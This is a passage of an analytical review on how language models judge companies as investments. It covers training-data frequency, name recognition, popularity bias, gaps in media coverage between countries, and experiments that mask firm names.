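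The same problem affects evidence from WallStreetBets, an online forum for individual traders. Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang found that AI use there tends to rise after surges in buying by individuals, and that higher trading volume and volatility follow. People may have become excited about a stock before they turned to a chatbot.

Chatbots could amplify whatever their users already want to buy. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* (2026) describes research from Goethe University in Frankfurt, which found that people were significantly more likely to buy stocks when they did their research with a language model rather than a search engine. The researchers' explanation is that users can prompt a model to confirm what they hope is true. If so, people who start with different favourites may become more committed to different stocks rather than crowding into the same ones.

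How much models agree depends on what one compares. Microsoft was near the top of every list in Zhi and colleagues' study, but no two models' full lists of recommended stocks had an overlap above 0.39. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports correlated bias among trading signals from independent models, though models can all lean towards buying without favouring the same stocks. FT Alphaville cites Bloomberg's report that models in Alpha Arena, a trading contest, made "wildly different decisions" from identical instructions.

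Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds using AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds, which suggests that the funds using AI were not crowding into the same investments. These funds may use AI very differently from someone asking a chatbot for stock tips, so the finding is weak evidence about households.

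AI agents still directly manage too little money to move a giant company's share price. If they put 20% of the roughly $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts into Nvidia, as ChatGPT did, they would hold $50 million of its stock, or about 0.001% of a company whose market capitalisation passed $4 trillion in 2025. Far more money may come from people who ask a chatbot for advice and then place the order themselves, but brokers' records don't distinguish those trades from any others.

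## Does a name's frequency in training data make a model confident, and is it right to be?

Dimino and colleagues suggested that models favour large firms because training text mentions them so often. Frequency could raise a model's confidence in at least three ways. The model may give a common ticker a higher probability than a rare one before it evaluates the firm at all. A well-known name may trigger recognition inside the model, which makes an answer more likely than a refusal. The model may also have learned more about a firm that appears more often in its training text.

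Frequent mentions of a firm justify more confidence only if the model has learned more about the firm from them, and that knowledge mainly justifies confidence in its answers about the firm. A model that has learned from twenty years of a firm's accounts should be surer of the firm's revenue, but those accounts may show that the shares are a poor investment.

### Common names are likelier text

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that Pythia-12B, an open model, completes a sequence of tokens more easily the more often that sequence appears in the Pile, its training data. The paper warns that this could distort multiple-choice tests, because the option label "a)" appears in the Pile more often than the other labels.

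*Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern in LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's average confidence was 0.68 for the rarest group of tokens and 0.88 for the most common group. Grammar probably explains part of the difference, since the most common tokens include words such as "the", which are easy to predict from the words around them.

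Grammar is less of a problem with names. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, calculated how probable each name was on its own and compared this with visits to its Wikipedia page. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models. It was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-32B, the same two types of model that Dimino and colleagues used. These models therefore tend to give famous names a higher probability even when they aren't asked for a judgement.

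The firm-size study compared the probabilities of two tickers without adjusting for this. An experimenter could adjust with a ticker-string baseline. The model would see the same two firms with a neutral request, such as to repeat either ticker, and the experimenter would subtract each ticker's log-probability on that request from its log-probability on the investment question:

*d* = [*ℓ*(A, question) − *ℓ*(A, neutral)] − [*ℓ*(B, question) − *ℓ*(B, neutral)].

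The adjusted preference for A is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>).

In the earlier example, the investment question gave Alder's ticker a probability of 0.18 and Tarn's 0.04, so the model seemed to prefer Alder with 82% confidence. Suppose the neutral request gives them 0.09 and 0.02. The question has doubled both probabilities, so *d* is zero and the adjusted preference is 50%. The apparent preference came entirely from how probable each ticker was without the investment question. If the neutral request gives 0.06 and 0.04, the question has tripled Alder's probability and left Tarn's unchanged, so the adjusted preference is 75%.

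A model that can repeat either ticker might repeat the one it prefers, so subtracting the baseline would also remove some real preference. The experimenter should therefore try several neutral requests.

The string effect may also be smaller for tickers than for names, because the prompt already contains both tickers and copying a string is easier than producing it unaided. A ticker's frequency also doesn't always match the firm's fame. Allstate's ticker is ALL, a string that is common for reasons unrelated to the company. So the string effect could have inflated some firms' scores without explaining why scores rise with size.

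### Choosing the more common of two names

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, ran the experiment closest to a choice between two firms. They asked models to compare countries, American states, universities, films and people, with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 212 million times in the public training data of the OLMo-2 models, and Brazil about 67 million times. Brazil is 15 times the size of France, so a model that picks the more frequent name will answer wrongly.

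The researchers trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated the correct comparisons, and tested them at many points during training. Early on, the models chose whichever name they had seen more often. Later they chose by position, always favouring the first name or the last. They learned to answer correctly only if the training text contained enough of the comparison sentences.

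Chan and colleagues then changed the training text so that all names appeared about equally often. The early preference for common names became much weaker, and it nearly vanished when they evened out both the ordinary text and the comparison sentences. This is good evidence that frequency causes the preference, which a correlation between fame and confidence couldn't show. The phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some models skipped a phase on some tasks.

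Late in training, frequency still had some influence on the small models, which were more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name. Favoring the more common name is a reasonable shortcut for a model that has learned little else, because countries mentioned more often also tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

None of the comparisons involved firms. Each had a correct answer, and the models gradually relied less on the shortcut as they learned those answers. The question of which firm is the better investment has no settled answer to learn, so models might rely on the shortcut for longer, but nobody has tested this.

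*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) provides some evidence that models don't simply prefer the names that appear most often in their training data. It compared models' rankings of news sources with the number of documents, in several large text collections, that contained both the source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. The test was narrow, since a newspaper can be well known without appearing in the same document as that phrase, and the collections were only stand-ins for the models' private training data.

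### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can also treat a name as familiar when it hasn't learned the fact a user wants. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text.

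They first sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

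The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the models answered questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The features therefore help control whether the model answers.

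Changing the features had less effect on the certainty the model expressed. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the balance between "yes" and "no" moved only a little. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Features that lead to refusal seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress these refusal features, so the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin.

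This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. To get clear effects, they had to change features by far more than the features normally vary. Activating the unknown-name features also wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

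Neither study tested firms, but the same thing could plausibly happen with them. A model might invent a 1987 revenue figure for a household name but refuse the same question about an obscure manufacturer. It is less clear how recognition would affect preference confidence. Dimino and colleagues allowed only two replies, so the model couldn't refuse. For recognition to raise a firm's score, the model would have to treat a familiar firm as better, and these experiments don't show that.

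### Are models surer of wrong answers that are popular?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked directly at the link between popularity and answer confidence. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and popularity in three ways:

- **Subject popularity** is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about the film, song or player in the question.
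- **Answer popularity** is the same count for the director, performer or city that the model named.
- **Co-occurrence** is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

These measures overlap because a famous director's films are often famous too. Ni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which show how confidence varies with one measure when the other two are held constant. The table gives the range across models for wrong answers only, so greater accuracy can't explain the higher confidence.

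| | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Answer popularity | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Subject popularity | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Models were more confident in a wrong answer about a film or song when the answer often appeared alongside the subject. The answer's popularity mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Neither measure made much difference for basketball players, few of whom are mentioned alongside any one city in many articles.

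Confidence had only a weak link with the popularity of a question's subject, such as the firm in a question about its revenue. Its link with the popularity of the answer, such as the firm chosen from two tickers, was stronger in some models but absent in others. Neither result suggests that fame alone would have a large effect.

The study also reports that models' wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. That was true of ChatGPT's answers about songs and basketball players, but the opposite was true for films. Its typical wrong answer about films had pages in 5 languages, while the typical right answer had pages in 21.

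Co-occurrence can be a sign that the model is right. When Ni and colleagues combined it with the model's own confidence, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 84% to 88%. Some of the confidence that comes from seeing two names together is therefore justified. The researchers note that their counts only approximate the training data and that their results are correlations.

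#### How much did the wrong options matter?

Abdallah and colleagues wrote several versions of 12,210 multiple-choice questions, changing only the wrong options, and gave them to 22 open models. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the option they chose, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

Most of that fall came from how the wrong options were chosen. The paper's appendix links the pattern to a version of the questions called the Popular Trap, in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Suppose the four options have popularity scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the right answer is the one with 0.2. A program that picked at random would be right every time it chose an option scoring below 0.3 and wrong every time it chose one above 0.7. Its accuracy would fall sharply as the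 popularity of the chosen option rose, even though popularity had no effect on its choices.

The abstract's claim that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap has the same problem. The figure matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions, where its accuracy was 31%. The two percentages add up to 97%, so nearly every mistake counted as a popular choice. The total is also 96% or 97% for four other models. The 66% therefore mostly measures how often DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong.

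Comparing accuracy across the versions is fairer. The models averaged 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% in the trap version and 43.3% when the right answer was the most popular option. Famous wrong answers didn't make these models less accurate overall. They may still have misled the models on some questions while helping on others, since a very famous option can be easy to rule out if it doesn't fit the question.

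Stronger models answered only one set of questions, 874 in all, and lost accuracy in the trap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops are probably too large to be due to chance, and are better evidence of a popularity bias than the fall from 0.45 to 0.03.

The detailed results don't suggest that popularity raised confidence. On the largest set of questions, which had randomly chosen wrong options, the correlation between a model's confidence and the popularity of its choice was between −0.12 and 0.05 for all 22 models. In the trap, the correlation was negative for 21 models, so most models were less sure when they chose the more famous, wrong options.

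The researchers' correction, which penalises popular options, raised accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. But the right answer there is always the least popular option, so always choosing it would score 100%. With randomly chosen wrong options, the correction added only 7 points. Applying a similar penalty to famous firms would make recommendations more varied, but not necessarily better.

### More text, more knowledge

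The evidence that frequency increases what a model knows is much stronger. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes research by Kandpal and colleagues in which models answered a factual question more accurately when their training text contained more documents related to it. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed those documents before training.

But the text has to contain the relevant fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often about 10,000 names and terms appeared in open training collections. They wanted to know when a model develops a simple internal rule for a type of fact, such as one that leads from a country to its largest city. Models recall facts better when such a rule exists. The rule's quality correlated more strongly with how often the two names in a fact appeared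 together (0.82) than with how often the first name appeared at all (0.66). For example, a firm that sponsors a stadium may appear in thousands of match reports that don't help a model learn its revenue.

This study's facts included companies' headquarters and chief executives, so researchers have already counted how often firms' names appear in an open training dataset. But no study seems to have compared such counts with a model's confidence in firms as investments.

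Familiarity may also make a model slightly harder to influence. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), text in the prompt had less effect on a Pythia model's answers when the names and answers were common in its training data. The correlation was −0.23, so frequency accounts for only a small part of the variation in this effect.

#### What models know about firms' revenue

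*Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, the largest test of what models know about firms, uses 197,011 questions about the yearly revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States, covering 1980 to 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. The remaining responses gave either a wrong number or no number.

Llama-3-70B gave the correct 2017 revenue for 54% of companies, but the correct 1995 revenue for only 6%. Because results varied so much by year, the researchers adjusted for the year before estimating how each characteristic of a firm changed the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25.

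The table shows how many times higher the odds are for a firm with ten times the market capitalisation. The last three columns show how the odds of a correct answer change when each measure of attention separately rises by one standard deviation.

| | Correct answer, tenfold size | Wrong number, tenfold size | Robinhood holders | Views of official filings | Abnormal institutional attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
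| Llama-3-8B | 2.87 | 1.83 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.74 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.63 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.51 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

All four models were much more accurate about large firms than small ones. Turnover among small firms doesn't fully explain the gap. Among 430 companies listed in all 43 years, a tenfold increase in size still doubled the odds of a correct answer for GPT-4o and slightly more than doubled them for Llama-3-70B.

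Wrong numbers also became more common as firm size increased, but much more slowly than correct ones. Suppose Llama-3-70B answers questions about a small firm correctly 20% of the time, with a wrong number 30% of the time and with no number the other 50%. For a firm ten times as large, the odds in the table imply about 41% correct answers, 34% wrong numbers and 25% with no number. The model gives more wrong numbers for the larger firm, but the share of its numbers that are correct rises from 40% to 54%.

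A user would be right to trust the model's figures more for the larger firm, but nearly half of those figures would still be wrong. The study recorded the model's answers but not their probabilities, so we don't know whether the model's confidence rises by the right amount.

#### Lasting familiarity or a burst of attention?

The measures of attention differ in how long the attention lasts. The number of Robinhood users who hold a stock reflects interest built up over time. Abnormal institutional attention measures attention shocks by comparing how much Bloomberg terminal users read and search about a firm with the level over the previous month.

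Abnormal attention was barely related to whether the models answered correctly, changing the odds by only 1% or 2%. The number of Robinhood holders changed them by 11% to 77%. This is what one would expect if models learn from years of accumulated text, to which one busy week adds very little.

The comparison is inexact because the Robinhood figures cover 2018 to 2020 and the Bloomberg figures 2010 to 2020, with different firms in each. The study also examined each characteristic separately, and stocks with many Robinhood holders are often large, so some of the Robinhood effect may be due to size. The effect of size is also measured in a different unit, a tenfold increase. Among American firms, a tenfold difference is probably close to one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which would make size by far the strongest predictor of the three.

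### Does knowing more about a firm justify preferring it?

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* also contains a small experiment on recommendations. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the past revenues of 2,751 companies and a forecast of each company's revenue for the next year. They then asked it to rate each company "buy" or "sell", or to say it didn't know enough to decide. A tenfold increase in company size raised the odds of "buy" by about 8%, lowered the odds of "sell" by about 1%, and lowered the odds that the model said it didn't know enough by about 6%.

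GPT-4o's willingness to recommend a firm's shares barely increased with the firm's size, while its odds of knowing the firm's revenue rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same range. The experiment covers one model and one year, and it let the model decline to choose, which Dimino and colleagues didn't allow. The results suggest that the preference for large firms depends on how the experimenter asks the question, and that knowing more about a firm doesn't necessarily lead the model to recommend buying its shares.

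Nor should it. Let *r* be how much a firm's shares will beat or trail the market, and let *m* be the best estimate of *r* from what a model knows about the firm. If famous and obscure firms do equally well on average, *r* averages zero in both groups, and so does *m*, however much the model knows. Extra knowledge changes only how widely the estimates spread:

variance of *m* = variance of *r* − average variance of *r* that remains once the model has used what it knows.

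With no useful knowledge, the variance of *m* is zero and every estimate is the same. As knowledge grows, some estimates rise and others fall.

Suppose a model can tell good investments from bad ones fairly well among famous firms but has no useful information about obscure firms. When it compares a famous firm with an obscure one, it might give a good famous firm a 70% chance of being the better investment and a bad famous firm 30%. If half the famous firms are good, the average is still 50%. Better information should therefore raise the model's estimates for some famous firms and lower them for others.

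Dimino and colleagues instead found that average scores rise with firm size. Greater knowledge alone would produce this pattern only if large firms really are better investments on average, and their mixed record against small firms doesn't establish that they are.

The models could be using "better" to mean safer, in which case large firms might deserve higher scores. But the justification would then be the firms' stability rather than how much the models have read about them.

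## What happens when the news is supplied or the firm's name is hidden?

Fame and strong fundamentals often go together, so a test is more informative if it keeps the firm the same and changes the information the model has about it. Researchers have done this by comparing models trained on text from different countries, adding news to the prompt, and hiding the firm's name.

### Two models, the same Chinese firms

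Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, compared an American model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1. They gave both models the names and tickers of 4,978 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, with no accounts, prices or news. Each model forecast each firm's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024 and wrote a short description of its business. The researchers scored the tone of the descriptions using a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. Both models' training text ends around the middle of 2024, so neither should have known the outcomes.

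ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese firms on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan a share higher, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. One might have expected the opposite, because human investors tend to favour their own country's shares and ChatGPT had probably read much less than DeepSeek about most Chinese firms.

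ChatGPT's extra optimism was a mistake, as its price forecasts missed by 12.3% more than DeepSeek's. The published averages imply that ChatGPT's average forecast was about 22.0 yuan per share and DeepSeek's about 19.6, while the actual average price was 19.3.

The paper also reports that the errors in ChatGPT's earnings forecasts were 68% larger, but this figure is harder to believe. It implies that the average error was 1.81 yuan larger, although the forecasts averaged only 0.97 yuan. A few extreme forecasts could explain this, or the paper could have scaled the errors in a way it doesn't describe.

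### The optimism followed the missing news

Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had missed most of the Chinese news about these firms. Over the two years before the models' cutoff, the average firm appeared in 26.9 articles in Chinese media and 1.7 in American media. The Chinese articles were more often negative than positive, while the American ones were very slightly positive on balance.

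For each firm, the researchers calculated a negative-news gap:

(*C* − *U*) / (*C* + *U*),

where *C* is the number of negative articles in Chinese media and *U* the number in American media. A firm with nine negative articles in China and one in the United States has a gap of 0.8. If only Chinese media reported the bad news, the gap is 1. The positive-news gap uses the same formula for positive articles. The averages were 0.78 for negative news and 0.39 for positive news.

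They then estimated how ChatGPT's lead over DeepSeek, meaning how much higher its price forecast was, varied with the two gaps. The published results imply roughly this relationship, in yuan:

lead = 2.3 + 2.7 × negative-news gap − 5.1 × positive-news gap.

When only Chinese media reported a firm's bad news and its positive-news gap was average, ChatGPT's forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. When only Chinese media reported the good news and the negative-news gap was average, ChatGPT's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower. ChatGPT's forecasts were therefore too optimistic when it had probably missed bad news, and relatively pessimistic when it had probably missed good news.

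At the average gaps, missing bad news adds 2.1 yuan and missing good news subtracts 2.0, so the two nearly cancel. The constant of 2.3 accounts for almost the whole lead, so this equation doesn't explain why ChatGPT was optimistic on average.

A second calculation provides the evidence that missing bad news caused the average optimism. It combines all the articles into one measure of how much more negative Chinese coverage was on balance. This measure accounts for about 1.9 of the 2.4 yuan, and the remaining lead is not statistically significant. The combined measure is probably a better guide to tone than the separate gaps, which can't compare a firm's bad news with its good news. For example, a firm with one negative article in China and none in the United States has the same negative-news gap as a firm with fifty and none.

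Chinese firms that also list their shares in the United States publish more in English and get more American coverage. ChatGPT's lead for these firms was about 30% smaller on price and 55% smaller on earnings. This fits the explanation, although firms that list abroad also differ from other firms in ways besides press coverage.

### What happened when the researchers supplied the news

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues changed only the prompt. They gave both models abstracts of all the Chinese articles about each firm from the previous two years, then asked for the forecasts again. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan on average, while DeepSeek's average hardly changed. The difference between the models was no longer statistically significant for price, earnings or tone.

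The table shows how ChatGPT's lead in price forecasts changed with this and other variations on the experiment.

| Variation | ChatGPT's average lead over DeepSeek, in yuan | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and ticker only | 2.42 | Yes |
| Forecast 12 months ahead instead of six | 1.85 | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | 1.66 | Yes |
| Prompt in Mandarin | 1.52 | Yes |
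| Web search allowed | 0.53 | Yes |
| Chinese news supplied | −0.80 | No |

Web search removed 78% of the lead, so someone using a chatbot with web search would see much less of this bias than the main result suggests.

Two further checks suggest that ChatGPT isn't simply the more optimistic model. Its lead was absent for 5,844 American firms, which both models' training data probably covered well. It was also absent for 100 invented firms with Chinese-sounding names, so a Chinese name alone doesn't seem to produce it, although a test with only 100 firms could miss a small difference.

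Cao and colleagues conclude that the Chinese news was missing from ChatGPT's training text rather than present but weakly learned. They argue that weakly learned facts would have competed with the supplied news, so some of the lead would have remained. But models readily follow text in their prompts, so the supplied news could just as easily have overridden weakly learned facts as provided missing ones.

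The supplied articles may also have corrected the model's outdated prices. Chinese shares had fallen far since early 2021, so a model that relied mostly on older prices would have forecast too high, whatever the tone of the coverage in its training data. That error would also come from missing information, but of a simpler kind, namely recent prices.

### The amount of coverage and its tone

ChatGPT's assessments of these firms were more favourable than DeepSeek's, even though ChatGPT had probably been trained on less text about them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured familiar firms.

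The rule fails because it considers only the amount of text. Let *P* be the number of positive articles about a firm and *N* the number of negative ones. The amount of coverage is *P* + *N*, while its tone can be measured as

(*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *N*).

Suppose a firm's home press publishes 8 positive articles and 12 negative ones, a tone of −0.2. The foreign press publishes 2 positive articles and 1 negative one, a tone of +0.33. A model trained only on the foreign articles would have less information about the firm but would rate it more favorably. If the foreign press doubled its coverage to 4 positive articles and 2 negative ones, the model would be more familiar with the firm but would not rate it higher, because the tone would still be +0.33.

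Tone could also help explain why models prefer large firms. In a position paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that firms that fail or quietly leave the stock market get little coverage, so training text may over-represent large firms that survived. If so, the stories models have read about large firms may be more favorable as well as more numerous. Kong and colleagues did not measure the tone of any training text.

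Cao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the finding that Qwen models prefer larger firms. Cao and colleagues compared two models' opinions of the same firm, while Dimino and colleagues compared one model's opinions of different firms. The price forecasts that Cao and colleagues used also measure optimism, and on their own they don't show how sure the model is.

### Hiding the name from the model

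Name masking means replacing a firm's name and identifying details in a prompt so that the model must judge the firm by the supplied evidence alone. If the model's judgement changes when only the name is hidden, the name must have influenced it.

In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) asked seven models to rate about 10,000 passages in which Japanese companies described their own results. The models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the company's name in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of ratings that rose or fell when the prompt included the name. The last column compares the average size of firms whose ratings rose with that of firms whose ratings fell, on a standardised scale. A positive number means that including the name tended to favour larger firms.

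| | Name raised the rating | Name lowered the rating | Size difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.63 |

Most ratings were the same with and without the firm's name, and nearly all the changes were of a single point. When a rating changed, the name usually helped the firm with GPT-4o and hurt it with Claude 3 Haiku. The name's effect had only a weak and inconsistent relationship with firm size. Qwen2-7B showed the largest difference by size, but this rests on only 52 changed ratings because the model usually failed to give a valid answer. For GPT-3.5, the name tended to help smaller firms, although the paper's text describes a bias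 against them.

These figures are approximate. A model may rate the same passage differently on two runs, which would exaggerate the effect of the name. The passages themselves could also have revealed the company, which would hide the effect. The two published prompts differ only in their opening lines, and the sample passage, from Nissan's accounts, mentions Nissan.

### When knowing the firm is a distraction

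A firm's name can affect a model's judgement because the model has memorised what happened next. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares surged in July 2020. Given only the company's name and the date, a model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to a price rise.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, describe another possibility, the distraction effect, which covers all the other ways that a model's training on information about a firm changes how it classifies a text. For example, a headline announcing that Google will publish its earnings tomorrow is neutral, but a model trained on text about Google having a good year might still classify it as good news.

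Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They then replaced the company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. A simulated portfolio bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for up to a day. The table shows its average daily return before trading costs, and the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

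| Headlines | Original | Masked | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of firms, training period | 0.25% | 0.31% | 7% |
| S&P 500 firms, training period | 0.11% | 0.14% | 2% |
| Wide range of firms, later | 0.16% | 0.11% | 23% |
| S&P 500 firms, later | 0.06% | 0.12% | 6% |

Glasserman and Lin reason that a model's memory of what happened next can help only with the original headlines, which name the firm. Headlines with the name masked still did better during the training period, so distraction by the name must have hurt more than memory helped. After that period, masking seemed to help only with S&P 500 firms, and the evidence is borderline.

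GPT-3.5 was also more likely to give a verdict, good or bad, on headlines about large firms. After the training period, firms with headlines it rated good had an average market capitalisation of $46 billion, and those with headlines it rated bad averaged $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for the rest. Clearer news about large firms may explain this, but masking also reduced how often the model gave a verdict. During the training period, it gave one on 33% of the original headlines about S&P 500 firms and 26% of the masked ones.

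When GPT-3.5 gave a verdict on the original headline but not the masked one, it was right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Its confidence in these cases seems to have come from recognising the firm without knowing anything helpful about it. In the later period, however, these verdicts were right 63% of the time, so the names may also have helped it draw on some useful knowledge.

For headlines about a wider range of firms, masking had the opposite effect and made the model more decisive. But the additional verdicts on masked headlines were wrong about 16 times as often as they were right. This is so much worse than chance that the figures may contain an error.

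GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer evidence favours leaving the firm's name in. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested headlines published from November 2023 onwards, after their models' training data ended. Sentiment scores from the original headlines predicted returns better than scores from masked headlines.

### Trading on a name alone

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested masking with models that traded shares in a simulation. The models could trade the 300 stocks in a major Chinese index and saw only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them.

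The full comparison used Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun. One version of the test removed even the price data, leaving only a list of stocks and the state of the model's account. Real tickers alone were enough to make the model trade. When invented codes replaced them, it kept its money in cash, which was sensible because it had no information about the stocks.

When it had price data, the model traded with or without the real tickers but gave different reasons. With real tickers, it called one company a "liquor leader" and another a defensive utility, which it couldn't have learned from the price data. With tickers and dates hidden, it cited recent returns, volatility and losses. With only the tickers hidden, it gave an odd mixture of reasons, praising the fundamentals of companies it couldn't identify and whose accounts it hadn't seen.

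A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what caused its decision, and here returns changed little when the reasons changed. When the model could look up price data itself, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. Names may still have changed which stocks it bought, since different portfolios can have similar returns.

### Can a model guess the hidden firm?

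Hiding a firm's name doesn't work if the rest of the text identifies the firm. A headline about a new iPhone points to Apple even without the company's name. When Wu and colleagues used standard software to replace names, dates and figures in transcripts of companies' earnings calls, GPT-4o mini could still identify 67% of the firms.

In 2025, Engelberg, Manela and colleagues developed a more thorough method they call entity neutering. One language model hides identifying terms and rewrites the text, then another tries to name the firm. These steps repeat until the second model fails. Using at most three rounds, Wu and colleagues reduced the share of firms that GPT-4o mini could name to 9%.

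Engelberg and colleagues applied their method to more than 500,000 financial news articles. According to the abstract published by the Universidad de Chile for a talk on the work, models identified the firms in the neutered articles no more often than chance. Among the articles that the models couldn't identify, sentiment readings from the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time. For most of these articles, the firm's identity made little difference to whether the model read the news as good or bad. This doesn't show how much a name matters when the model has no article to read, as when it chooses between two tickers.

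Some trading systems now hide identities from the start. For example, the system in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) replaces the names of companies, subsidiaries and products. Price data may need less disguise than text, but it can still hint at a firm's identity. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify stocks from masked data, and the best model's five guesses included the right stock 10.2% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for five random picks from 300 stocks.

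A model that recognises a firm despite its hidden name may give the same answer with and without the name, which makes the name seem unimportant. Famous firms are probably the easiest to recognise, so hiding the name is likely to work worst for the firms where any effect of familiarity should be strongest.

### What masking takes away

Masking can also remove facts that a careful analyst would use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company announcing 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may be another sign of trouble at a struggling retailer, but at a very profitable technology company they may show that managers are controlling costs. The two announcements look the same once the company's name and the number are masked.

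To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o mini read 2,488 earnings-call transcripts and estimate the probability that S&P would lower the company's credit rating within a year. All the transcripts came from after the model's October 2023 cutoff, so it is unlikely to have remembered the outcomes. When the model's estimate from the original transcript was one standard deviation higher, the actual chance of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher. The figure was 4.7 points with simple masking and 4.9 with neutering, so the masked estimates were less informative. Results were broadly similar with GPT-4o and o3-mini.

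Some of this loss came from hiding figures and dates, which both methods hid along with the firm's identity. The association recovered to 5.8 points when the researchers used simple masking but left the numbers visible, and also when they left only the names of people and organisations visible. Names and numbers seem to provide some of the same context, and comparing original and masked text can't separate their effects unless the numbers stay in both versions.

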